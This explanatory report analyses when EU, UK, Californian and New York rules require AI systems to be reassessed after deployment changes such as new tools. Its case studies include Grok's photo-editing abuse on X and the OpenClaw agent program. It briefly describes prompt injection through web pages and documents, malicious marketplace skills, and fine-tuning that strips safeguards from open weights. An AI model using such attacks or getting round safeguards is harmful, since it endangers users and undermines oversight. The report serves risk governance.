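The AI Act's separate rules for models require providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce that risk. Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) addresses deployment changes much more clearly than the high-risk rules do.

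Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Signatories choose and justify these points in their safety frameworks. The suggested criteria are time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute (computation used to run the model) and affordances. Even if the weights stay fixed, time passes, and user access, inference compute and affordances can change. If the lighter tests, monitoring or incident reports give cause for concern, the signatory examines the risk more closely or carries out a full assessment.

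Measure 7.6 governs the Model Report, which a signatory gives to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks. The measure gives five examples:

- A condition that the company had named in advance as one that would defeat its justification has come true.
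- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate.

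An update requires the full process of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, but the company can keep earlier work that is still appropriate. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish both the assessment and the update before it releases the change. Otherwise, it has a reasonable time after learning of the problem.

The glossary treats a model with access to different tools as a different version of the same model, so a company would have a weak defence if it argued that a new browser tool changes only the product. The Code also requires assessments to consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software into which the model may be integrated. It does not explicitly classify every new tool as a deliberate change to a model, but that is the most natural reading when the developer is the one adding the tool.

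Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk in three groups. The first is capabilities, including using tools and operating a computer. The second is propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. The third is affordances and other circumstances of release, which covers nearly every deployment change discussed so far. The last column of the table below relates them to the formula for expected loss.

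| Deployment change | Source of risk in Appendix 1.3 | Main effect in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A browser or other tool | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | More opportunities for harm, larger losses |
| Many copies at once | Scalability, including parallel operation | More opportunities |
| Fewer human approvals | Level of human oversight | Higher chance of harm |
| A wider release | Number of business users and end-users | More opportunities |
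| A more fragile setting | Vulnerability of the environment affected | Larger losses |
| An unsuitable new purpose | Use that does not match the model's capabilities or propensities | Higher chance of harm |

Signatories use the appendix to identify risks once an assessment has begun, not to decide whether to begin one. A larger number of users does not by itself require an assessment, but under the appendix, a company carrying out a full assessment must consider more than capability scores.

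Signatories must also update the report every six months for their most capable models. One exception is when capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last update. The Code's condition is stricter than OpenAI's, which mentions only capabilities.

A similar condition applies when a company seeks lighter treatment for a model on the grounds that it is as safe as one already assessed. The model must score no higher than the assessed one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A version with the same weights and scores could therefore fail this test because it has different tools.

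The main limit is that only systemic risks count. Signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also look for others, such as risks to public mental health, but a browser agent that occasionally deletes someone's emails would not usually qualify. The company is also the first to judge whether a change is material. It has to publish only a summary of its report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may not learn that it decided not to update the report.

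According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What platforms must assess before a launch

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online services rather than to AI as such. Its strictest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and which the Commission has formally designated. Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, at least once a year and before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual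 turnover.

The trigger depends entirely on what the new function does to the service. A platform could need a special assessment for an old model with a new button, but not for a much better model if the change was unlikely to have a critical impact. This avoids the difficulty with general-purpose chatbots under the AI Act, because every designated platform already has an assessment to compare the change with. The Digital Omnibus builds on this arrangement by making a very large platform's own risk assessment the starting point for reviewing an AI system that forms part of it, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

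The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 sets a lower threshold. A service must reassess its risks from illegal content before it makes a significant change to any aspect of its design or operation. If children are likely to use the service, it must also reassess the risks to them. The duty covers smaller platforms as well as the largest ones. Ofcom, the regulator, suggests in its guidance that a change is more likely to be significant if it alters the risks found in the last assessment, affects a vulnerable group or weakens existing safety measures.

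As passed in 2023, however, the UK Act applies mainly to services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography sites. A chatbot that only answers its own user may fall outside it. If the company adds a search function covering several websites, or a feed where users share the chatbot's images, this can bring the chatbot within the Act and create a legal duty to assess the service, even though the model is unchanged.

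### Grok's image features on X

The social network X has included the AI assistant Grok in its service since 2024. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), users generate text and images with it and get background information on posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could also ask it to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that people used short instructions to have Grok undress children in images and put them in sexualised positions.

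Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample of Grok's images.

A separate image program with the same model could produce the same pictures, but X made the abuse easier because photographs of possible victims were already on the network. It also made the harm greater because an altered image could spread there among people who knew the person in it. In the formula, X increased both the opportunities for harm and the loss from each image.

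The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, these include illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission is also examining whether X carried out and submitted a special risk assessment before deploying functions that significantly affected its risk profile.

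To prove a breach of that duty, the Commission has to show that the new functions were likely to have a critical impact and that X did not assess them properly beforehand. It does not have to establish whether X changed Grok's weights. X could argue that it had offered image generation since 2024 and that its regular assessments already covered Grok. But an assessment of creating pictures from written descriptions would have been weak evidence about editing photographs of identifiable people, where sexual misuse was easy to foresee.

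Ofcom had opened its own investigation into X two weeks earlier, on 12 January, partly to examine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. The same launch therefore raised the question of reassessment under both laws.

The EU case still appeared to be open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle called it a critical stress test for the DSA. It is separate from the €120 million fine the Commission imposed on X in late 2025, partly over the design of its blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported in September that X is challenging that fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department. More than ten months after the Grok proceedings began, there is still no ruling on what counts as a critical impact for an AI feature.

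Since 2 December 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus has also banned some AI systems that create sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Developers may still build a model that can produce the images. A provider that removed an essential filter could therefore make a lawful system unlawful without changing the model's weights, so it has good reason to review safeguards after any change that might weaken them.

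### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

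Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in their transparency reports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives the frameworks some legal force in California.

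SB 53 does not define a substantial modification. Instead, a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether a new tool or agent mode should count:

- **Against:** The Act identifies a frontier model by its training compute, including the compute for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A browser adds none.
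- **For:** The report has to state the model's intended uses and restrictions. An agent mode may change both, leaving the old report out of date.

An added tool can count as a substantial modification, but nothing in SB 53 clearly requires a developer to treat it as one. The penalties give companies a reason to write narrow criteria, since a developer that promises to report every major new tool can be penalized for breaking that promise. When the rule applies, it requires publication, and the developer's framework determines whether the company must also run new tests.

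New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. It requires the same report for new and substantially modified models, so it leaves much the same doubt about whether adding tools counts as a substantial modification. It differs more on enforcement, because it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

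A developer can choose to apply one broad rule everywhere. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and also on SB 53, and included a section on updating model reports. A company that used the EU's wording on additional tools in the framework it published in California would have to follow that wording there too.

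The US federal testing arrangements of 2026 centre on government access to new models before release. The government has not published enough detail to show whether a developer must resubmit a model for testing when it adds a tool or an agent mode.

### The same browser tool under each rule

In the earlier browser assistant example, an unchanged chat model gains access to its users' logged-in accounts. Suppose the company offering the assistant also built the model, and nobody markets the assistant for hiring or another high-risk purpose.

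Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software products such as apps and browser extensions. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, and its definition of a substantial modification closely follows the AI Act's. CERRE describes draft Commission guidance under which companies should consider whether an update creates new routes for attack, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Adding browser control does all three, because any web page can carry a prompt injection.

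| Rule | Does browser control trigger it? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably not, unless the Commission treats the assistant's broad marketing as covering high-risk uses | If it does, a conformity assessment, from December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it materially undermines the reasons for accepting a systemic risk | Full assessment and updated report before release |
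| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably, if the assistant is an app or extension and the first risk assessment did not cover the change | New conformity assessment, from December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | Only on a designated platform or search engine, if a critical impact is likely | Risk assessment before launch |
| UK Online Safety Act | Only on a service the Act covers, if the change is significant | New risk assessment before the change |
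| California's SB 53 | Only clearly if the developer's criteria include new tools | Transparency report by launch |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Transparency report by launch, from January 2027 |

Small differences in the facts can change these answers. If a vendor added the browser to a hiring tool that had already passed a conformity assessment, the AI Act would probably require a new assessment, because the tool could now look up candidates online and act on what it found. If X gave Grok the same browser and let it post the results, X would have to consider both platform laws before launch.

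The Code of Practice comes closest to a general rule for deployment changes, since it names additional tools as a possible reason for an update. But it applies only to companies that sign it and only to systemic risks. A method for taking over millions of browser agents at once might be a large enough risk to count as systemic, so a signatory would have to consider how many people will use the browser as well as what it can do.

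The draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act fits the ordinary version of this risk better. A reviewer who applied its factors would go straight to prompt injection, whatever the size of the model or the company. Until those duties begin in December 2027, a company whose model is too small for the systemic-risk and frontier rules could add browser control to a general assistant, and none of the laws in the table would require it to repeat any tests.

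## Changes made by other companies and by users of open weights

In the browser example, one company built the model and added the browser. Often another company or the user adds it. A trigger works only if the party it binds makes the change or learns of it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, refers to a use or integration in OpenAI's own systems, so a customer's product built on the same model doesn't meet that condition. The customer usually hasn't promised to reassess anything.

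### Who can add a tool, and what the developer can see

Most businesses reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the developer's computers and get text back. If a business has connected tools to the model, its requests usually include descriptions of them, and the model's output can specify one to run. The business's software then runs the tool. The developer may therefore see that a tool for sending email exists, but not whether a person approves each email or whose inbox the tool uses.

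| Who adds the affordance | What the model's developer can observe | What it can forbid |
|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | The whole change, before launch | Anything, by not launching it |
| A business using the API | Requests and replies, but not what happens on the business's systems | Uses that break its terms, by closing the account |
| The author of an agent program or plug-in | Traffic from people who run the program with its model | Access for that program, if it can recognise the traffic |
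| The end user | Settings in its own product, and little in anyone else's | Options in its own product |
| Anyone holding open weights | Nothing directly | Uses that break the licence, but it can't cut off access |

CERRE doubts that a provider with many API customers can monitor everything they do, and notes that even a provider with few customers may know little about how they use its system. Someone who writes an agent program is even harder to reach, because they may not be a customer at all. The program's users supply their own accounts and choose their own models, so neither the program's writer nor the model's developer knows which combinations people will run.

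### Who becomes responsible under EU law

Article 25 of the AI Act can move legal responsibility to whoever makes the change. In the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
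- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, it must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. A company that turns a chatbot into a hiring tool needs all of this for its own assessment.

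However, the original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that the Act is unclear about what form this restriction must take and whether the provider must back it up with technical measures. A separate rule requires suppliers to agree in writing what information and access they will give the provider of a high-risk system. Suppliers cannot opt out of that rule in the same way, but it exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

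According to CERRE, the Act also doesn't appear to require the company that makes a change to tell the original provider. The provider could therefore keep relying on an assessment that its customers' changes have made out of date.

General-purpose models have a different test. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines under which a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is training compute:

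compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵ to exceed the threshold. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, and considers that the original provider could not reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk.

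Someone who only adds tools uses no training compute, so they don't meet the compute criterion, however much the tools let the model do. The criterion is only indicative, and the Commission could in principle argue that a set of tools had significantly changed a model's capabilities. But the guidelines discuss modification almost entirely in terms of further training. They treat a company that builds a model into a product as a possible provider of the AI system, not of the model. Unless the system is high-risk, its provider has little duty to test it.

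Most fine-tuning also falls below the threshold, including the low-compute kinds that produced large gains in the review by Davidson and colleagues. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission judges whether the model poses systemic risk, though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary. Tool use can therefore add to the original developer's duties, even though the person who connects the tools does not take on the duties of a model provider.

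The one-third criterion appears unchanged as of December 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. A newer set of answers from the AI Office may be more useful for tools. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under these answers, duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. Operational control is relevant to tools because whoever connects a model to a bank account controls that connection, regardless of how much compute they used.

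*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a legal article from June 2026, also divides duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers based on control and foreseeability. CERRE (2025) had argued that assigning the main responsibility to one party can be useful before a product goes on sale because it avoids duplicated work, but that rigid roles become counterproductive afterwards, when harms are harder to foresee and more parties contribute to them. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how companies along the supply chain should share responsibility.

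### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, first released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, is an open-source agent program that gave existing models wide access to people's computers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it works. A program called the gateway runs on the user's computer and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. When the user sends a message, the gateway collects the chat history, the available add-ons and the permitted tools, and passes them to a language model. The agent can then write code and run programs on the computer.

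OpenClaw needs a command line, permission to read and write files, and credentials for the user's online accounts, according to Adversa AI, a security company. It has all the privileges of the person who runs it and often works unattended. It also keeps a memory between sessions and can load add-ons, called skills, from a public marketplace named ClawHub. Moving a model from a chat window to OpenClaw therefore makes nearly every assumption of a chat assessment false at once.

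The program spread quickly. Admin By Request, another security company, reports that it gained 25,000 GitHub stars, a sign of interest from programmers, in a single day in the last week of January 2026. Counts of the copies that strangers could reach over the internet differ widely. Adversa AI cites growth from roughly 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, and Admin By Request gives over 135,000 by mid-February. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) reports 63,070 in March, while *ASTELD* (2026) gives about 500,000 for late March. Different counting methods probably explain much of the variation, so the figures are good evidence of fast growth but not of any particular total.

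*ASTELD* explains that the gateway was meant to communicate only within the user's own computer, so none of those copies should have been reachable. Configuration mistakes, cloud hosting and some users' deliberate choices put them on the open internet, and more than 15,000 had known flaws that let an attacker run code on them. OpenClaw's author had assumed it would run on a trusted local machine, but users exposed it to the internet without consulting anyone.

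CyberDesserts reports that investigators identified more than 1,184 malicious skills in the marketplace, and that audits found harmful code in about one package in twelve. SC Media's *Reports shed light on more OpenClaw vulnerabilities* reports that about 7.1% of skills exposed passwords, access keys or card details. It also says that attackers could use a prompt injection in a Google document to open a hidden way into a user's computer.

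*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. It traces how ordinary software weaknesses become more serious when combined with a model's memory, tools and stored credentials. It groups the 543 remedies suggested in those posts and issues into seven strategies and concludes that no single fix would be enough. People chose what to report, so the sample can't show how often users were harmed.

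*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) classifies the exposed copies as a deployment problem rather than a failure of model safety. That is right for a gateway left open to the internet, which retraining the model would not close. It is less true of prompt injection, because the browser tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 suggest that a more resistant model would have helped.

Anthropic's best-known response was a change to payment. From 4 April 2026, subscribers could no longer run OpenClaw on their flat-rate Claude plans. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that people could still use the same Claude models with outside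 agents if they paid by usage. In May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside agents again, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

Higher prices may have reduced the number of agents running, but the remaining agents had as much access as before. The episode still suggests that a developer hosting its own model can put conditions on a particular agent program. For example, the developer could require human approval for payments, although it would struggle to check that the program enforced this on a user's computer.

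Researchers outside the companies that supplied the models did some of the reassessment. By mid-February, Shanghai AI Laboratory had added OpenClaw agents to its risk report, in the Moltbook experiment that Liu and colleagues described.

EU law would not clearly have required anyone to repeat an assessment. Writing OpenClaw did not involve training the underlying models, and the program was a general assistant rather than a tool for a purpose the law lists as high-risk. The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring reassessment, but it binds only the model's developer. The developer would first have to notice that people were using its model this way, then decide that this use undermined the case for accepting a systemic risk.

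### Assessing open weights before release

A developer that hosts its model can close a user's account, but it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. This is one reason OpenAI's framework lists such a release as a trigger. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of its tokens in late 2025.

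The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) is by Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Z.AI knows the practical problems well but has a commercial interest in keeping open-weight releases possible.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take them back. It can't monitor how people use them or trace misuse to its source, and a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. The weights are also available to everyone from ordinary users to organisations with as much computing power as the developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users then only have to download. Companies can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful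 requests.

Reassessment triggered after release can do little about changes that other people make to open weights. The framework's call for retesting after changes in tool use or agent capabilities suits the developer's own next release. But if a stranger connects a command line to weights downloaded a year ago, the developer may never hear of it, and a worrying test result would come too late to withdraw the model. The developer therefore has to do most of the assessment before release.

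Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend testing a range of possible versions of a model instead of a single product. Testers fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, edit its weights and try to remove its safeguards, to find the most a well-resourced group could get from it. Current safeguards hold up poorly. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data withstands fine-tuning much better, but a search tool can supply it again.

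The framework then weighs four things together:

- the environments in which people may deploy the model
- the people or failures that could cause harm
- the capabilities that make the harm possible
- society's ability to withstand and recover from it

A release crosses the threshold when the first three outpace the fourth. This is a qualitative judgement. Publishing the weights widens the first two, so an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one.

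The margin *g* that a developer leaves for better scaffolds also has to be larger for open weights. It has to cover every tool, scaffold and fine-tuning method that people will use for as long as the model circulates, whereas the margin for a hosted model only has to last until the next assessment. The framework includes no method for estimating the margin for open weights, and it covers tampering with weights in far more detail than adding tools. It also omits loss of control from its list of risks, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A developer that followed the framework closely could therefore learn a lot about its model's knowledge of weapons but much less about how the model behaves with a command line.

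Staged release gives developers some evidence about real use before they publish a model's weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026. It gave vetted security partners access first, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights last. While a developer hosts the model, it can see which tools people connect and can still halt the release. After full release, the developer depends on others, such as the websites that host models. On those sites, restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

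### Whether developers can foresee later uses

This kind of assessment can look unfair because developers must answer for products that strangers may build years later, with tools that don't yet exist. The Commission's guidelines give this objection some support, since they state that an original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of a very large modification. Concordia AI and Z.AI themselves leave open who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

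The public would also lose out if developers stopped publishing weights. Open models let organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises, researchers examine a model's internal workings, and people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. A small developer might withhold its weights rather than accept a duty with no clear limit.

The objection is strong against making developers liable for every later use, but much weaker against requiring tests before release. In mid-2025 nobody could have predicted OpenClaw's marketplace or the mistakes its users would make. But companies were already selling agents that could run commands, so developers could easily foresee that people would connect open models to a command line. A developer can test a model with a command line, a browser and persistent memory without knowing which product will supply them. It can't test a model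 with laboratory equipment that nobody has invented, and it would be reasonable to expect the developer only to state that limit in writing.

The framework also reduces the burden by basing tests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Models well below the closed frontier need only simplified tests, while models that exceed it need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Using marginal risk partly addresses the worry about unknown scaffolds, because a new agent program that works with any model also improves the alternatives. But releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, so developers also need to review the cumulative trend rather than compare each model only with the one before it.

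## Deciding which changes need review and what to test again

A developer that publishes its model's weights has to do most of its testing before release, but one that hosts its model can review each deployment change as it comes. To keep the work reasonable, the hosting developer has to identify which parts of the old assessment each change affects and redo only those.

### From a proposed change to a decision

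The team proposing a change first describes the system before and after it, including the tools, permissions, data sources, users, purposes, safeguards, running time and number of copies. "Before" means the last fully assessed configuration, which may be several updates older than the current product. METR's example framework also lists interactions with other AI systems and exposure to malicious users, which a product team could easily leave out.

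A reviewer then lists the claims in the existing assessment that depend on any part of that description. A claim is a statement the company relied on when it accepted the risk, such as "only the user can give the model text" or "a person approves every purchase". If the assessment contains only test results, the reviewer has to work out the assumptions behind them.

The affected claims determine how much work the company needs to do.

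| Level of review | When it is enough | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Note on file | No claim depends on the change, or earlier tests already cover it | Records the change and the reason for not testing |
| Light tests | A few claims might weaken, and the likely harm is small or easy to reverse | Runs short tests, many of them automated, in the new configuration |
| Partial reassessment | At least one important claim no longer holds, but others clearly do | Designs new tests for the affected claims and reviews the safeguards |
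| Full reassessment | Most claims are in doubt, or reviewers can't tell which ones still hold | Repeats the whole assessment |

METR's example has only light tests and full assessments. During development, a company would run light tests before giving a model new tools or letting new teams use it. It would run a full assessment after any material change in affordances or in the assumptions behind accepting the risk. A partial reassessment falls between the two and suits many new products built on an old model. OpenAI's review of dots, which kept Astra's capability levels, was roughly a partial reassessment.

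Testers need to examine only the affected claims, but they should use the configuration customers will get and set the pass marks before seeing any results. The company then launches the change, launches it with limits or holds it back. If the company launches the change, it should name the events that would make it reconsider the decision, such as a successful attack or a doubling of users, and a person with authority to switch the feature off.

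### How US nuclear plants screen changes

Choosing the level is the hardest step to write rules for, and many frameworks rely on a word such as "significant" or "material". US nuclear plant operators use a more detailed test, set out in section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which revised the test, explains that it dates from 1962 and was meant to let operators make some changes without prior approval.

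The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, has eight criteria that operators use to compare a change with the plant's final safety analysis report. That report describes the plant, its limits and the accidents its designers analysed. Each criterion has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Criterion for a nuclear plant | Possible question for an AI system |
|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in how often a known accident occurs | Could a known failure happen more often? |
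| More than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions | Could a safeguard fail more often? |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of a known accident | Could a known failure do more harm? |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of a malfunction | Would more harm follow if a safeguard failed? |
| A possible accident of a different type | Could the system cause a kind of harm that nobody assessed? |
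| A possible malfunction with a different result | Could a safeguard's failure lead to something new? |
| A limit for a barrier against radioactive release is exceeded or altered | Does the change break or move a fixed limit, such as a cap on payments? |
| A departure from the approved method of analysis | Does the system pass only because the company changed the test? |

The operator applies the criteria itself. If a change meets any of the eight, or requires new technical specifications in the plant's licence, the operator must obtain a licence amendment from the NRC before making it. Otherwise it can make the change but must keep a written evaluation of why it needed no amendment and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The rule also covers tests that use equipment outside the limits in the safety report or in ways that conflict with the report's analyses. An operator may therefore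 need approval to use unchanged equipment in a new way, much as the maker of an unchanged medical device may.

Operators can screen out minor changes before applying the eight criteria. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a draft from the industry's trade body, suggests asking whether a change reduces redundancy, creates an unreviewed interaction between systems or makes a manual feature automatic. In one example, an operator replaces the mechanism that moves a valve, which normally stays open so that emergency cooling water can flow. If the new mechanism does the same job, the operator needs no further evaluation. But if the operator keeps the valve closed and relies on it to open automatically in an accident, it has to apply the eight criteria. An AI company makes a similar change when it replaces a person's approval with a classifier.

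The criteria leave less room for argument than a general word such as "significant". A change that meets any one of them needs review, so an operator can't excuse a more harmful accident by making it rarer. So does a change that makes a new type of accident possible, even if the known types become no more frequent. The criterion on methods addresses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's concern that an operator might revise its safety analysis first and then show that a later change satisfied the revised version. An AI developer could do the same by adopting an easier prompt-injection test shortly before it gives its model a browser.

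The NRC also treats whether a change needs approval as a separate question from whether it is safe. In 1999 it dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because people confused the two. An operator who is confident that a change is safe may still have to request approval, and the same could apply to a product team that is sure its browser is safe.

The rule still relies on the word "minimal". Before 1999 an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". The NRC found that reading this phrase strictly created a significant burden with no clear safety benefit. It set the new threshold well below the "significant increase" in a separate rule on licence amendments, reproduced in FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment*. Some commenters thought "minimal" was also too vague, so the NRC explained it further. For example, an increase in accident frequency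 counts only if it is discernible and attributable to the change, and consequences have not increased if they stay within the worst case already analysed.

The NRC proposed three numerical definitions of "minimal" for radiation doses. Most commenters preferred 10% of the difference between the calculated dose and the regulatory guideline. An AI developer could use the same rule. If prompt injections succeed in 1% of tests and the company's limit is 5%, a rise of up to 0.4 percentage points would count as minimal.

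The NRC's baseline is less suitable because operators compare each change with the plant as it now stands, including earlier changes they made without approval. Ten successive changes that each used up 10% of the remaining difference would together use up 65% of the original difference. If operators had to compare each change with the plant as last approved, as device makers do with the last cleared version, they would need approval once the total passed 10%.

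A general assistant also has no complete list of accidents to compare a change with. Almost any new tool lets it fail in some new way, so an AI version of the test would need to count a new type of failure only if it could cause at least a minimum level of harm.

Detailed criteria alone don't end disputes. In *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, Thompson (1997) asked the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to consult on guidance, partly because industry practice differed from what NRC staff expected. The industry's guidelines supplemented the revised rule with worked examples, and the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) accepted a later version of those guidelines.

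The test may soon become more flexible. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July proposal that would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change more of their analysis methods without approval if they had an acceptable programme for checking those methods. The proposal did not appear to be final by 28 October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same executive order. AI developers would find it harder to use risk estimates this way because they have little data on rare failures of new agents.

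### Weighing a review against its cost

A review is worthwhile when

chance that it finds an unacceptable risk × harm then avoided > cost of the review, including delay

The chance that a review finds a serious problem depends on how likely the change is to have one and how likely the reviewers are to notice it. Suppose a new browser tool has a 20% chance of a problem that would cause $2 million of harm (both numbers are invented), and that the company would fix any problem it found.

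| Level of review | Chance of finding the problem if it exists | Expected harm avoided | Cost, including delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on file | 0% | $0 | About $0 | $0 |
| Light tests | 40% | $160,000 | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Partial reassessment | 85% | $340,000 | $100,000 | $240,000 |
| Full reassessment | 90% | $360,000 | $600,000 | −$240,000 |

The partial reassessment is the best choice here. A full one would cost $500,000 more and avoid only $20,000 more in expected harm. But if the possible harm were $10 billion, the full reassessment would be better whenever the chance of a problem exceeded 0.1%. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability, so for catastrophic risks a company should set the level of review in advance instead of calculating it for each change.

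The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it expects to pay for only 10% of the harm, light tests cost it $20,000 and save it only $16,000. The larger reviews are even worse for the company, so it has no financial reason to do any of them, although its users would benefit from all except the full review. This is a strong argument for making some reviews compulsory.

Delaying a safety fix can cause harm. If a company holds back a better injection filter for a week, its users spend another week with the old one. The company could release an urgent fix after light tests and finish the review later, but it shouldn't skip the review just because the change is meant to improve safety. The NRC makes operators evaluate even the changes they make to meet its new requirements. In its example, a plant adds a diesel generator to cope with a power cut, but the new connection might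 make important electrical equipment more likely to fail.

### Missed changes, needless reviews and split changes

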